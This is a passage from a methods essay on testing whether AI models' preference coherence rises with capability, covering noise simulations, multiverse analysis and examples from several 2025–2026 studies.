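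Chawla and colleagues' bootstrap test is closer to what is needed, because it simulates a single ranking with the same number of answers as the real data. But it tests one language model at a time, and no published coherence study appears to have used such a simulation to check the correlation between coherence and capability.

Choosing realistic errors for the simulation is difficult. If researchers estimate the noise by fitting a single ranking, the estimate will include real inconsistency. The simulated models will then be too noisy, and researchers may dismiss a real trend. Estimating noise from repeated answers to the same question reduces this problem, because those answers vary even when the ranking is perfect. Researchers should also run the simulation with a known decline in $\tau$. If the procedure rarely detects that decline, a null result from the real data is only weak evidence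 against one.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Some analysis choices, such as which capability index to use or how to treat ties, have no single right answer. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of these choices and reports all the results, usually as a curve from the smallest estimate to the largest. Three coherence measures, four capability measures and three denoising rules already make 36 analyses.

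*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed an earlier study in 3,072 ways. Only six of these reanalyses matched the original findings on all four outcomes. In about a third, at least one outcome trended in the opposite direction, and in another third, at least one statistical model could not be fitted.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates how quickly the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is growing, and uses a similar check to test an extrapolation of that trend. It varies one source of uncertainty at a time, with 10,000 random changes for each: the sample of tasks, the sample of repeated runs, the sample of AI systems, the weighting, and the settings of the statistical fit. Showing the results side by side lets readers see which source matters most. For a coherence trend, the equivalent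 sources would be outcomes, repeated answers, model families and scoring rules.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research judgment with that of human experts, applies the same approach with 1,000 draws per change. One of its measures of progress had a median doubling time of 13.5 months. Changing the analysis kept the median between 11.9 and 14.7 months, but the middle 80% of estimates from resampling ran from 9.5 to 22.3 months, so limited data added more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. For another measure, *TasteVal* also selected the date of a break in the trend separately in each draw, so the results included the uncertainty about that date. A coherence study should likewise repeat the utility fit in each draw instead of resampling finished scores.

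Results belong on the same curve only if they estimate the same quantity. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to studies that use language models to classify text, separates linear and logistic regressions for this reason. A coherence study should likewise separate single-answer cycle rates from estimates of $\tau$, and pooled slopes from slopes within families. In that paper, some language models failed to classify more than half of the texts, and the failures were unevenly spread across the political parties being compared. Each analysis should therefore include its rate of missing answers.

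The published results of Wang and colleagues already form a small multiverse analysis. For preference strength, they report correlations for two datasets, individual tasks or whole categories, six alternative capability measures, and both Pearson and rank correlations. All 48 correlations are positive, so the sign doesn't depend on these choices. They range from 0.35 to 0.84, with a median of about 0.58. But every result uses the same models and the same single answers, so an error in the answers would affect all 48. Running the simulated models through the same 48 analyses would show how much of the median correlation could come from noise and order bias, without any difference in the underlying rankings.
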